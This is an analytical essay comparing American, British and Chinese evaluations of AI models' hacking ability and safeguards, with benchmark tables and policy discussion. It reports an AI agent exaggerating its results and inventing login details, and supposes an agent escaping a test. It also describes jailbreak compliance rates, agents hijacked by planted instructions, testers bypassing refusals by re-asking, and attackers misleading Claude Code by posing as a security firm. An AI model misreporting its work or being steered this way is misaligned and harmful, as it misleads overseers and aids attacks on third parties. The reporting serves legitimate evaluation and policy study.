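The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

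That December, CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on two tests: CyBench, the set of hacking puzzles that the Shanghai laboratory used, and CVE-Bench, in which models try to exploit known flaws in web applications.

| Model | CyBench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | 49.5 | 42.2 |
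| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Safeguards differed even more than ability. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Like CNCERT's warnings about OpenClaw, the agent findings concern attacks on a model's users rather than misuse by them.

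CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April and judged it about eight months behind the best American models overall, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures. V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, based on a sample of the questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI's estimate of the gap is probably more accurate, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

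CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. But when testers gave it ten exploit-writing tasks to carry out as an agent, without stating a harmful purpose, it refused none.

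Refusing those tasks might not have been right, because defenders also write exploits to check that a flaw is real. The result mostly shows how little the task alone reveals about intent, which is why developers of closed models also check who the customer is.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. On average, it reached step 17 of the British network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This put it roughly level with Opus 4.6, released that February. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as a possible explanation for the gap. This would fit the result, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits provides no examples to copy.

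In the joint test, the testers ran the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers cannot use those models that way. Once Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3, anyone could use it much as the testers did. For an attacker without special access, the models therefore differed less in practice than they did in the test.

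### Do Chinese tests agree?

Chinese and Western findings largely agree that safeguards are weak. CAICT found in July 2025 that 15 Chinese coding models complied with more than 60% of requests designed to get past their refusals. Its later tests of agents on phones exposed a weakness much like the one CAISI found in GLM-5.2. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August 2026 model was similarly vulnerable to determined jailbreaks. Chinese testers reached these results with their own methods, so the results can't be attributed to American hostility to DeepSeek.

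The Chinese and Western findings also agree on how the leading models rank. Kimi K2 was far below GPT-5.2 in the Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 scores, and Concordia found DeepSeek's August model less capable of harm than the best proprietary models.

Scores on CyBench agree less well. DeepSeek-R1 came first in the Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 test with 25% and last in CAISI's with 16.7%. Chance could explain the gap in scores, because the laboratory gave each model one run at 40 challenges, which leaves a margin of about 13 percentage points either way on a score of 25%. DeepSeek-R1 may also have ranked lower in CAISI's test because most of the other models there were newer than those tested in Shanghai.

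The leading scores are harder to reconcile. Concordia's best CyBench result for the third quarter of 2025 was 40.0, while CAISI measured 73.5 for GPT-5 in the same quarter. The Shanghai laboratory reported that no model had crossed its 40% yellow line, but it had tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4. CAISI measured 46.9 for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, before the Shanghai laboratory finished testing.

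Differences in the number of attempts, the agent software and the amount of computing probably explain most of this gap. AISI found that models kept improving on its simulated network up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A threshold expressed as a percentage of tasks solved therefore means little unless testers also fix these test conditions. If CAISI's set-up was closer to what a capable attacker would use, at least one available model had already crossed the early-warning threshold that the Shanghai laboratory thought had not yet been reached.

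Access matters too. By running downloaded weights, CAISI avoided the slow online service that may explain DeepSeek-R1's zero on PACEbench.

### A gap of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

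CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro does not contradict this, because it covers mathematics, science and general programming as well as hacking. The two agencies agree almost exactly on GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

AISI values the gap because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. But the benefit depends on that access. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. A Chinese bank shut out in this way might benefit from a shorter gap, because it could download a comparable model sooner.

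AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) described Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks, which have stronger security than the old ones. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 did not. These differences are too small to show that Kimi is more capable.

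Neither model completed the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, already had. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the gap between them was still about five months. Martin adds that each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42 and that the networks again had no human defenders.

The British result is also a discouraging outside check on Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the model's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, even though AISI did not jailbreak or alter it. Removing the material may have kept the model behind the best closed models, but it still completed attacks that no open model could have managed a year earlier.

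### Which attackers each side names

AISI and CAISI test hacking ability regardless of whether the attacker is a criminal or a government. The difference between Chinese and Western findings about who the attackers are comes from other Western sources, mainly intelligence agencies and the companies that run the models. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts used by state-linked hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

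Chinese writing on AI misuse mostly concerns either terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, as in the CISS essays, or China's dependence on technology that other countries control. One exception is the Shanghai laboratory's threat model, which includes state-backed groups that strike strategic targets, though it names no country. Another is the state security minister's September 2026 warning about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which named American products but not American hackers.

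Chinese agencies have accused the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time. Both accusations concerned particular attacks, and neither was an attempt to measure what AI adds.

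Each side therefore writes about the other's state hackers and rarely about its own. A Chinese scholar who published on misuse by Chinese intelligence would take a serious personal risk. Western analysts are freer to criticise their governments, but their frameworks also seldom classify American or British intelligence operations as misuse. The omission limits the Chinese analyses more because they give so much of their attention to non-state actors. A state has the money and skill to retrain an open model, run it at scale and keep the operation secret.

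### The campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

The best-known accusation involving AI came from Anthropic in November 2025. The company said it had detected a spying campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a few of these organisations.

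According to Anthropic, the attackers divided the work into steps that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test its defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Anthropic ran the service and could see the attackers' instructions and Claude's actions, so it was well placed to report how they used the model. Its evidence about who they were is much harder to judge, because it did not publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious code samples, that would let other investigators compare the campaign with known groups. Several security researchers criticised the report for this.

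Others doubted how much AI had contributed. The attackers relied mostly on existing, ordinary hacking tools, and Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and invented login details that did not work. AI can also do a large share of the work without giving attackers much uplift, since an agent can take over thousands of routine steps that a skilled team could have automated in other ways. Some critics added that an AI company gains from making its products look powerful, although it also has an obvious reason not to advertise that spies used them.

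Beijing denied involvement and said that China opposes hacking. The denial is weak evidence by itself, because a government would probably say the same whether or not it was responsible. But the public evidence does not establish who was responsible. It is reasonable to accept that the campaign happened much as Anthropic described, and to be less confident that the Chinese state was behind it.

The case also fits the Chinese tests of the time better than it first seems to. PACEbench tested models working alone, whereas Anthropic reported that people chose the targets and made the main decisions, and that most attempts failed even with that direction.

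### Is "security" a way to hold China back?

Sun Chenghao worries that "security" may become a tool against Chinese technology, and American officials have given some grounds for this. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI" and the state of international competition. Its announcement of the results covered DeepSeek's cost and popularity as well as jailbreaks.

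It also counted how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that treated these narratives and the models' vulnerability to attack as parts of one problem. Beijing's standards also combine political and technical risks. In both countries, hacking results are better judged separately from political ones.

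Those results hold up fairly well. British and Chinese testers found similar weaknesses, and CAISI's later reports suggest that it does not always find against China. In 2025 it stressed that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

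The comparisons do favour American companies in one respect. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards using the downloaded weights, but it tested the American models with the filters their developers add to their public services. CAISI warned that Z.AI's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could do with a download, but less fair for a business choosing between two online services.

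The Chinese objection is stronger when it concerns access, because the order on Mythos keeps Chinese defenders from using a better model. An accurate test of DeepSeek does not stop anyone in China from building one. Washington can reply that it has no reliable way to give a Chinese power company access while keeping Chinese intelligence out, and Anthropic's 2025 report made that reply more persuasive to Americans. China's draft export rules of October 2026 rest on similar reasoning, since they would restrict foreigners' access to AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

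Chinese developers have made practical use of the Western tests. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the joint British and American test gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% and the top American models an average of 76.2%. Three weeks later, Z.AI's notes for GLM-5.3 gave the same score for Kimi K3, which the company probably took from that test. Moonshot announced its cuts to the next model three months after the test, and the poor report on Kimi K3's safeguards may have contributed to them.

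### What the two governments have discussed

The dialogue agreed in May 2026 and Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington dealt with misuse only in general terms. For cyber misuse, the most useful outcome could be the planned channel for communicating about incidents. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, investigators might at first suspect the Chinese state. Chinese investigators might likewise suspect the US government if an American agent escaped from a test and attacked Chinese systems. A quick exchange of facts could prevent a dangerous misjudgement, but each government would have to believe the other's account, and neither would readily admit to an operation of its own.

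Non-state attackers are the easier subject because both governments can oppose them without conceding anything. This may partly explain why the CISS scholars focus on them. Sharing information about malicious users, as Kyle Chan proposes, would be a natural next step, but it would be hard while American companies suspect that some of those users work for the Chinese government.

China and the United States have discussed state hacking directly before. In 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, and the United States later accused China of breaking it. A similar promise about AI agents would be even harder to verify, because an attacker who uses a downloaded model leaves no record with the model's developer.
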